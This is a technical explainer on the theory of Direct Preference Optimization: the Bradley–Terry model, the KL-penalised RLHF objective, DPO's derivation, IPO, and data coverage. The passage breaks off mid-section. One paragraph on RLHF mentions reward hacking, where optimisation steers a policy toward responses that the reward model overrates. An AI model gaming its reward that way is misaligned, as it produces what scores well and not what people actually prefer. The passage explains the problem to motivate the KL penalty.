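# Theoretical analysis of Direct Preference Optimization and the model classes it assumes

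## What DPO replaces, and why its theory uses simplified models

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips the scoring model and minimises a single loss on the comparisons. The paper proved that, under certain assumptions, both methods produce the same language model. One of those assumptions is that the language model can assign any probability to any response, which no real network can do. Much of the later theory studies what still holds when the model is more restricted.

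### A language model as a policy

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write a response, it draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

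A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability even when it is excellent, which is one reason the formulas below use logarithms and ratios.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The theory of DPO treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the entire response as the action.

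Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. The model can then continue documents well, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that nothing in the pretraining objective makes it follow instructions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and raise the log-probability of those answers. This objective weights every token of a demonstration equally, and the data contain no examples of worse answers to avoid.

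### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons supply the missing information, and they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Developers sample two responses to a prompt from the fine-tuned model and ask a person which is better. Each judgement yields a triple of the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. An annotator may instead rank four to nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

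To turn comparisons into something a model can maximise, both RLHF and DPO normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate sports teams. It supposes that each response has a true reward r*(x, y), a number that nobody observes, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

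The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance.

Under the formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of reward. Reward gaps also add up, so if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula requires that they choose A over C 88% of the time. Human preferences may not follow this rule. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people's choices can even run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison.

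### The two stages of RLHF

The older procedure, two-stage RLHF, begins by fitting a reward model r_φ to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. Training minimises

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

averaged over the preference pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, and 1.31 when it puts it behind by 1. Statisticians would recognise this as logistic regression on the outcome of each comparison.

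In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the language model changes. The policy π_θ, where θ stands for all its adjustable weights, generates responses, and an algorithm adjusts θ to maximise

average reward r_φ(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. For a single prompt,

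KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

A simple example shows the tradeoff between reward and KL divergence. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Shifting the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 and creates a KL divergence of 0.37. If β is 1, the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.53. If β is 2, it falls to 0.16, and a smaller shift would be better.

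Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing movement away from the reference policy. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first problem is more serious, because enough optimization will lead the policy to responses that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues explain that the direction of the divergence helps against this, because the penalty grows without limit as the policy puts weight on responses that are nearly impossible under the reference policy.

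*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this procedure to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The procedure takes a lot of computation. The policy must keep generating new text during training, and because tokens are discrete choices, developers cannot simply differentiate the objective. They usually use a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the expected reward.

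DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry model, the reference policy and β, but removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling. It replaces the learned reward with an implicit reward, equal to β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. It fits this implicit reward to the preference pairs by ordinary gradient descent.

### The parts of a transformer

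These policies are nearly always transformers, and a coarse description of a transformer is enough for the theory of DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) divides a language model into two parts.

The larger part, the backbone, is a deep neural network. It reads the text so far and outputs a hidden embedding h, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. The other part is the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with h is that token's score. A softmax then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

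π_θ(next token = v | text so far) = exp(W_v · h) / Σ_u exp(W_u · h).

The model repeats this for each position in a response, with a new hidden embedding each time. The probability of the response is the product of these probabilities.

Everything after the hidden embedding is a well-understood formula, but the backbone is hard to analyze. It stacks many layers of attention, an operation in which each position in the text collects information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the text. All prompts and responses also share the same θ, so a training step that raises the probability of one response will usually change the probabilities of many others, including ones that no annotator saw.

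### Policy classes, and whether the target lies inside

The policy class of an architecture is the set of all policies it can express as θ varies. For a transformer this set is large, but it is a small fraction of all conceivable policies. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 responses of twenty tokens. A table with a free entry for each would need that many parameters for every prompt, and a network has at most some trillions in total. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) centre their critique on the point that DPO's design assumes such a table, while practitioners apply it to networks with far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs.

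A target is realisable if the model class contains it. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and training can only find a compromise. For example, a policy with one adjustable number might be built so that responses B and C always have equal probability. Even if people prefer B to C, no amount of data will make this policy give B a higher probability.

The same distinction applies to reward models, and the reward class can be realisable when the policy class is not, or the reverse. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, consider separately whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the best policy. They observe that theorists commonly assume realisability but that it often fails in practice. Their example is InstructGPT, whose developers used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train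 policies of up to 175 billion.

The model is also misspecified if human preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. No assignment of rewards can then reproduce those preferences, so changing the network's size or architecture cannot fix the problem. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) separate this structural error, the error due to a network that is too small, and the error due to limited data.

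The empirical loss is the loss on the finite dataset available, and the population loss is what it would become with unlimited data. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1 and ten people compare them. Eight might well choose the first, and the gap that best fits an 80% preference is 1.39. With more and more annotators, the share would approach 73% and the fitted gap would approach 1. The population loss still depends on how the data were collected, because it gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. When a model is misspecified and cannot fit every pair, those weights affect which solution minimizes the loss.

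### What a theorem about DPO can establish

It helps to keep three questions apart when reading this literature:

- What is the minimiser of the loss?
- Does the policy class contain it?
- Does gradient descent reach it?

The minimiser is the easiest to find. Wills and colleagues recall the standard result that the population loss is lowest when the predicted log-odds of each preference equal the true log-odds, provided nothing restricts the predictions. For a 73% preference, the predicted log-odds would be 1. This result depends only on the loss, so it holds for any model that can make such predictions.

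Whether the model class contains the target policy depends on the architecture. If it doesn't, the loss still has a minimum within the class, or at least an infimum, but the corresponding policy may be undesirable.

Reaching the minimiser also depends on the training algorithm. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), which analyses a variant of DPO, uses general theory to guarantee that training reaches a stationary point, where the slope is zero, under standard conditions. Such a point may be far from the best one. If the loss is convex in the parameters, so that its graph is shaped like a bowl, every stationary point is a global minimum.

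Authors do not label these questions consistently. Shi and colleagues use "exact optimisation" to mean unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean a perfect optimiser on a finite dataset, and treats the number of gradient steps separately. A reader who assumes the phrase means the same thing in both papers will misread the bounds.

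### Why the proofs replace the transformer

DPO and reward modelling share the loss −log σ(z), which is convex in the margin z between the two responses. If z were a linear function of the parameters, the loss would be convex in the parameters too. But a transformer computes z through dozens of layers of attention, so z is not linear in the parameters and the loss is no longer convex in them.

Mathematicians can prove some things about transformers directly, but only in narrow cases, as two papers on problems other than DPO illustrate. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that training converges, but only for a simplified "linear" attention and from a starting point already near the optimum. It does not settle whether the same holds for the softmax attention used in ordinary language models. *Transformers Efficiently Perform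 In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) handles a non-convex loss, but only for a single layer and one specially constructed task.

Theorists therefore use simpler models that they can analyse, and their choice depends on what they want to know. To study only the minimiser, they can treat the policy as a table and ignore architecture. To study gradient descent, they need a model whose training follows equations they can solve. Razin and colleagues, for instance, let each hidden embedding move independently. They justify this partly because it has helped explain other behaviour of neural networks and partly through experiments on real models, which is more support than most simplifications have. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use a linear approximation of the network, but they still have to compute its features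 numerically from a real model because the matrix that describes training under this approximation has no closed form for self-attention.

The simplified classes, in the order in which the following sections take them up, are these:

- Tabular policies have a free probability for every prompt and response.
- Log-linear policies apply a softmax to a linear function of fixed features.
- Policies with few parameters can be any smooth network too small to express every reward, which theorists examine close to the reference policy.
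- ReLU networks compute a score for each response from simple piecewise-linear units, and approximate more scores as they grow.
- Linearised networks replace a real network with its first-order approximation around the reference model.
- Networks with freely moving hidden embeddings keep the unembedding matrix and the softmax, but swap the backbone for a separate trainable vector for each possible text.

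## The original derivation, with a free probability for every response

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for tabular policies, for which the second stage of RLHF has an exact solution. They rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, which gives a loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons.

### The best policy for a known reward

For a single prompt x with known rewards r(x, y), the second stage of RLHF maximises

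J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of these products, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof in a few lines. Write the KL divergence out as a sum, merge it with the first sum and take out a factor of β:

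J(π) = β · Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x) ).

By the definition of π_r, the numerator inside the logarithm equals Z(x) · π_r(y | x). Since Z(x) is the same for every response, it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes only when π = π_r, so that is where J is highest.

For a numerical example, suppose that a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1:

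| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log ratio of optimal to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

Here Z is 2.793. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL divergence of 0.32, so it scores 1.03, which is log Z. The reference policy scores 0.7. A policy that always answers C scores 0.39, because its divergence of 1.61 is subtracted from its reward of 2. The optimal policy depends heavily on β, choosing C more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1 and 23% of the time at β = 10.

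The formula is older than DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence for each response, and the optimal policy as the posterior. The formula describes the target of RLHF, which a training run may miss because, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, PPO and similar algorithms maximise approximations of J.

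### From the formula to a loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Now let r be the true reward r*, and write π* for its optimal policy. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

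P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) ).

The right-hand side contains no reward and no partition function. It predicts human choices from two policies, and one of them, π_ref, is already available. The other can therefore be fitted to the data by maximum likelihood. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

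L_DPO(θ) = −average of log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ),

where the average is over the preference pairs.

The implicit reward is r̂_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). The DPO loss is −log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l)), the same loss that trains a reward model in RLHF. At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.693. If annotators rank several responses at once, the same substitution works in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.

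In the example, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are the log ratios in the last column. They increase by exactly 1 from A to B and from B to C, as the true rewards do. Each is 1.027 below the true reward, because the implicit reward omits the term β log Z.

### Why the missing constant does no harm

Not every function can be an implicit reward. The probabilities π_θ(y | x) must add up to 1, so the average of exp(r̂_θ/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy must also be 1. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the example break this rule, because they give an average of 2.793.

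Rafailov and colleagues showed that a tabular policy loses nothing this way. They call two rewards r and r′ equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f of the prompt alone. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and the rewards 5, 6, 7 are equivalent in this sense. Two lemmas follow:

- Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because f(x) cancels in every difference.
- Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) multiplies both the numerator of the closed form and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which leaves the ratio unchanged.

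The choice between equivalent rewards therefore does not affect the final policy, so DPO needs to represent only one reward from each equivalence class.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that if β is positive and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, then every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) for some model π. To prove it, take any reward r in the class and subtract β log Z(x). The result is still in the class, because Z(x) depends only on the prompt. It equals β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) by the rearranged closed form, so π_r is the required model.

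There is also only one such reward in each class. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differed by f(x). Then π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every y. Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) is zero and the policies are the same.

The model in the phrase "for some model" is π_r, a distribution with an exact probability for every response. The theorem proves only that π_r exists, not that a given network can produce it. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that their reparameterisation loses no generality, which is true for tabular policies. But a network can represent only rewards whose optimal policies lie in its policy class, so choosing a policy network also restricts the reward model. A later section examines this problem.

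### Where each assumption enters

One step is still missing, which is to show that minimising the DPO loss produces π*. Consider a single pair, and let p be the true probability that an annotator prefers y₁. Write z for the difference between the two implicit rewards. With unlimited data the loss on this pair is

−p · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · log σ(−z).

Its derivative is σ(z) − p, so the minimum is at σ(z) = p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, z then equals the true reward gap. A tabular policy can match the gaps for all pairs at once. If the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, these gaps determine every ratio of probabilities, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the policy must be π*.

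RLHF also gives π* when the reward model is perfect and the optimisation is exact. A perfect reward model recovers r* up to a function of the prompt, and by the second lemma that function does not affect the optimal policy.

| Assumption | Where the argument uses it |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted policy | In the closed form, where KL(π ‖ π_r) has to reach zero; in Theorem 1, where π_r has to be available; and in the last step, where one policy has to match every reward gap |
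| Full support | In the inversion, which divides by π_ref(y \| x) |
| Bradley–Terry preferences | In the cancellation of Z(x), and again in the last step, where σ(z) = p has to give the true reward gap |
| Unlimited data | In the last step, where the share of annotators choosing y₁ has to equal p |
| Exact minimisation | At the very end, where training has to return the minimiser |

Full support is the easiest of these to satisfy, because a softmax gives every token a positive probability. The others are idealisations. For example, most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, which gives a poor estimate of p. The next section covers the consequences.

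The theorem gives DPO and PPO the same ideal end point, but real training runs can stop well short of it. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared algorithms over 22 training runs. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. The two methods would have tied if both had optimised the same objective perfectly.

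### What a training step does

The gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L_DPO = −β · average of σ( r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ].

The bracket is a direction in parameter space, and a small step along it increases the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong outcome, namely that an annotator would choose y_l. (The last formula in the paper's appendix has the two rewards the wrong way round inside the sigmoid. The version in the main text is correct.)

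Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. If the implicit reward becomes higher for the preferred response by 2, the weight drops to 0.12, and if it becomes higher for the rejected response by 2, the weight rises to 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly, and the other pairs gradually have less effect.

The weight also keeps the model from degenerating. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises log π_θ(y_w | x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l | x) without this weight. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the method can keep lowering log π_θ(y_l | x) indefinitely. On a summarisation task it produced meaningless text, including a summary that consisted almost entirely of the word "when".

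The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not directly on which response is now more probable. Suppose the reference policy gave y_w a thousandth of the probability of y_l, and training has raised that ratio to a hundredth. The implicit reward already ranks y_w first, so the weight is below 0.5, although the policy is still a hundred times more likely to produce y_l.

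### The objection that the equivalence is conditional

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* bases an objection on this difference. It argues that the derivation of DPO implicitly assumes that the optimal RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Its main theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this assumption holds for every pair in the data. When it fails, the paper argues, RLHF still balances reward against the KL penalty, while DPO only increases the preferred response's advantage relative to the reference policy.

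The closed form provides a way to test this claim. Dividing the formula for y_w by the formula for y_l removes Z(x) and leaves

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] · exp( (r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l)) / β ).

In the Bayesian reading, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the strength of the evidence. Suppose the reference odds are 100 to 1 against the preferred response, the reward gap is 1, and β is 0.5. The exponential factor is then e^(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4. The odds under the optimal policy are still about 13.5 to 1 against the preferred response, so the supposed hidden assumption fails.

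DPO nevertheless has the same optimum. Its population loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the true gap of 1. The implicit reward gap is β times the change in the log odds, so the log odds must rise by 2. This multiplies the odds by 7.4 and again leaves the preferred response less likely than the other, by 13.5 to 1. The two methods therefore agree in the kind of case where, according to the theorem, they diverge. Chen, Malladi and colleagues derived an equivalent identity two years earlier, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). They stated it for perfectly optimised DPO and RLHF, with no condition on the reference policy.

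The theorem treats the labels incorrectly. In an appendix, its authors accept that substituting π* into the Bradley–Terry model is valid whichever response π* ranks first. To prove that the objectives diverge, they take π*, shift some probability from y_l to y_w, and show that the DPO loss falls. But that step counts only the labels that favour y_w. With a reward gap of 1, 27% of annotators choose y_l, and the population loss should include their labels too.

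Raising the implicit reward gap from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13 if all the labels favour y_w, but raises it from 0.58 to 0.66 if 27% of them favour y_l. With one-sided labels, raising the gap also lowers the loss for pairs that satisfy the paper's condition, so the argument does not distinguish them from pairs that violate it. One-sided labels are a problem for DPO because they leave a tabular policy with no finite minimum, but they do the same to a tabular reward model.

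The equivalence therefore needs the five assumptions in the table and no extra condition on the reference policy.

### Whether the fault lies with DPO or with the KL penalty

Even with perfect data and perfect optimisation, a method that learns from human preferences can produce a policy that gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. DPO inherits this property from the KL-penalised objective.

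*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* grants that RLHF ends up with the same ranking, but defends RLHF as more transparent because its developers can diagnose the problem and change β or improve the reward model, whereas a falling DPO loss does not reveal it. This difference is small, since DPO has the same β, and in the example any value below about 0.22 would put the preferred response ahead. Developers can also compare the probabilities of the two responses at any point in training, because computing the DPO loss already requires them.

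Chen and colleagues calculated how low the loss on a pair must be before the policy ranks the pair correctly. If the reference model's log odds against the preferred response y_w are c, the loss must fall to −log σ(βc). For odds of 100 to 1 and β = 0.5, this is 0.095, and the policy would have to predict a 91% preference for y_w. If only 73% of annotators prefer y_w, a well-fitted policy should never rank the pair correctly.

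They also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the Pythia run that they present in detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest. The KL penalty probably explains only part of this. On another dataset, they used the recorded votes of several annotators to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would achieve. For Zephyr-7B, a public DPO model, this was 99% at the median value of β. Its actual accuracy was 42%, so most of its errors came from falling short of the optimum.

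*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* gives a far less favourable estimate of the optimum itself. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1, it finds that the optimal policy would rank 45.5% of pairs wrongly. The two estimates use different models and data, and also very different measures of the reward gap. Chen and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as a preference very close to 100%, which implies a large gap. In the later paper, the gap divided by β averages 0.20, so the gap itself averages 0.02, which would be a 50.5% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. The scores behind this figure were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the 45.5% is likely too high.

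Even so, the reference log odds vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 47 in the same measurement. A reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 would shift them by only 10. Differences in length may account for much of this variation. If the average token has a log-probability of −1, fifty extra tokens lower a response's log-probability by 50. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer, which tends to lower their rank in such comparisons. When they divided log-probabilities by length, Zephyr's ranking accuracy rose from 42% to 54%.

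Length also makes it risky to interpret these rankings as preferences. A policy could write long, careful answers nearly all the time and still give each one a lower probability than some short, bad answer, because it spreads its probability over so many of them. A wrong ranking on a pair is therefore weak evidence about what the policy will usually write.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute the problem to the objective itself. Their standard is stricter: a policy should favour one response over another in the same proportion as people do. The KL-penalised optimum meets this standard only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives all valid responses equal probability. Otherwise it inherits the reference policy's bias, even with a perfect reward model. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does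 not remove the bias.

Xiao and colleagues tried to do without the reference policy by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses, which in theory makes the policy match human preferences exactly. On OPT-1.3B, a small language model, this raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model, from about 7 to 2,344. They suggest that the reward model had probably not learned to reject the vast number of meaningless responses, and they had to bring the reference policy back to identify plausible text. The reference policy gives low probability to gibberish but also, mistakenly, to some good answers, and the objective cannot distinguish the two cases.

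*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* keeps the KL penalty and adds a term that rewards the policy for ranking preferred responses first. The resulting method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss:

γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x) ),

where γ sets the strength of the new term. A pair must now reach a larger implicit reward gap before its loss becomes small. For whole responses the inverse probabilities are astronomically large, so the margin needs rescaling in practice, and the paper also describes a simpler version with a constant margin.

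A stricter variant, E-CPOC, starts from a hard constraint that the preferred response must lead by a chosen amount. It sets the margin as if the true reward gap were zero, so it needs no reward model but overshoots the required lead. In the example with odds of 100 to 1, if the constraint requires a lead of 2 to 1, constrained RLHF would stop at 2 to 1, while E-CPOC would continue to about 14.8 to 1. The paper proves that E-CPOC's lead is at least as large as constrained RLHF's, although it calls the two methods provably equivalent.

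CPO did better than DPO in the paper's experiments. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and DPO won 28.9%. The difference grew when the researchers deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO then scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects win rates for length.

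These results are good evidence that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor, but they do not show that it helps by correcting the rankings. The researchers tested a version of DPO that removes the supposed flaw directly by setting the reference log odds to zero whenever they are negative. It scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge.

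## Which responses are compared: coverage, hard labels and speed of convergence

The derivation of DPO assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all of a prompt's possible responses to one another. Real datasets usually have one label for each pair, and the pairs include only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Both limitations cause problems even for a tabular policy, so a larger network would not help.

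### One label per pair

With only one annotator, the share p who prefer y₁ is either 0 or 1. If it is 1, the derivative of the loss, σ(z) − p, is negative for every finite implicit reward gap z, so gradient descent can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the gap. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this makes the KL penalty ineffective, because the probability of the rejected response goes to zero as the gap grows without limit, whatever the value of β.

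β still affects how far the policy has moved by the time the loss is small. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.01, the implicit reward gap has to reach 4.6. This means changing the log odds by 4.6 if β is 1 and by 46 if β is 0.1. Developers who stop training early therefore keep some of the restraint, but the limit that training approaches does not depend on β.

A few more labels per pair would not solve the problem, because even if only 80% of people prefer y₁, three annotators will agree unanimously 52% of the time. If a response appears only once and loses, the DPO loss also pushes its probability towards zero because of that one judgement. Azar and colleagues expect this to be common when the dataset is small and the number of possible responses is large. They also trained a tabular policy on three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO put all the probability on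 A at every β they tried.

A tabular reward model has the same problem, but Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage RLHF avoids it in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits and outputs finite rewards. The second stage then balances a finite reward against the KL penalty. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally.

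### A finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which RLHF measures preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward of a response equals, up to a constant, the average log odds that people prefer it to a response drawn from the data. Log odds have no upper limit. Raising the probability of preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the log odds, more than the 2.20 added by raising it from 50% to 90%.

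Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself. It maximises

P(a response from π is preferred to one from the data) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. This objective does not need the Bradley–Terry model either, because it refers only to how often people prefer one response to another. It leads to a squared loss on each pair:

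L_IPO = average of ( h − 1/(2β) )², where h = log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ).

The target is 1/(2β) because each comparison counts twice, once in each order. In the order (y_w, y_l), the label is 1 and the target for h is 1/β, while in the reverse order the label and the target are both 0. Reversing the order only changes the sign of h, so the best compromise is halfway between 1/β and 0.

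In terms of the implicit reward gap βh, IPO's target is 1/2. If several annotators label a pair and a share p of them prefer y₁, the gap that minimises the loss is p − 1/2. For a prompt with only two responses, the two methods compare as follows:

| Share preferring y₁ | Implicit reward gap under DPO | Implicit reward gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.38 |
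| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

If everyone prefers y₁ to y₂ and the reference policy gives them equal probability, IPO gives y₁ a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% at both values of β.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which exaggerates narrow preferences and understates strong ones. The criticism is fair if IPO is compared with a DPO that knows the true preference probabilities, but with only one label per pair, DPO also sets the same infinite target for every pair.

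A finite target may also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference policy's log odds against the preferred response exceed 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the threshold is 5, or odds of about 150 to 1. The log-probabilities of whole responses can differ by dozens, so this threshold is low.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out a problem with both DPO and IPO. Their losses control the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from the reference policy.

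### Responses that no pair includes

Azar and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix with three responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, but the data include comparisons only between y₁ and y₂. The loss then fixes the ratio of those two probabilities and does not constrain the probability of y₃. If the ratio should be e, or about 2.7, the policies (0.49, 0.18, 0.33), (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.007, 0.003, 0.99) all fit perfectly, up to rounding.

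Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version. If you start with any minimiser of the DPO loss, multiply the probabilities of all the compared responses by a common factor, and distribute the remaining probability among the other responses in any way, you get another minimiser.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to work out when this matters. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and they define two conditions:

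- Global coverage requires π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, every prompt and every response.
- Partial coverage requires a bound C_ε on the same ratio, but only for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most ε.

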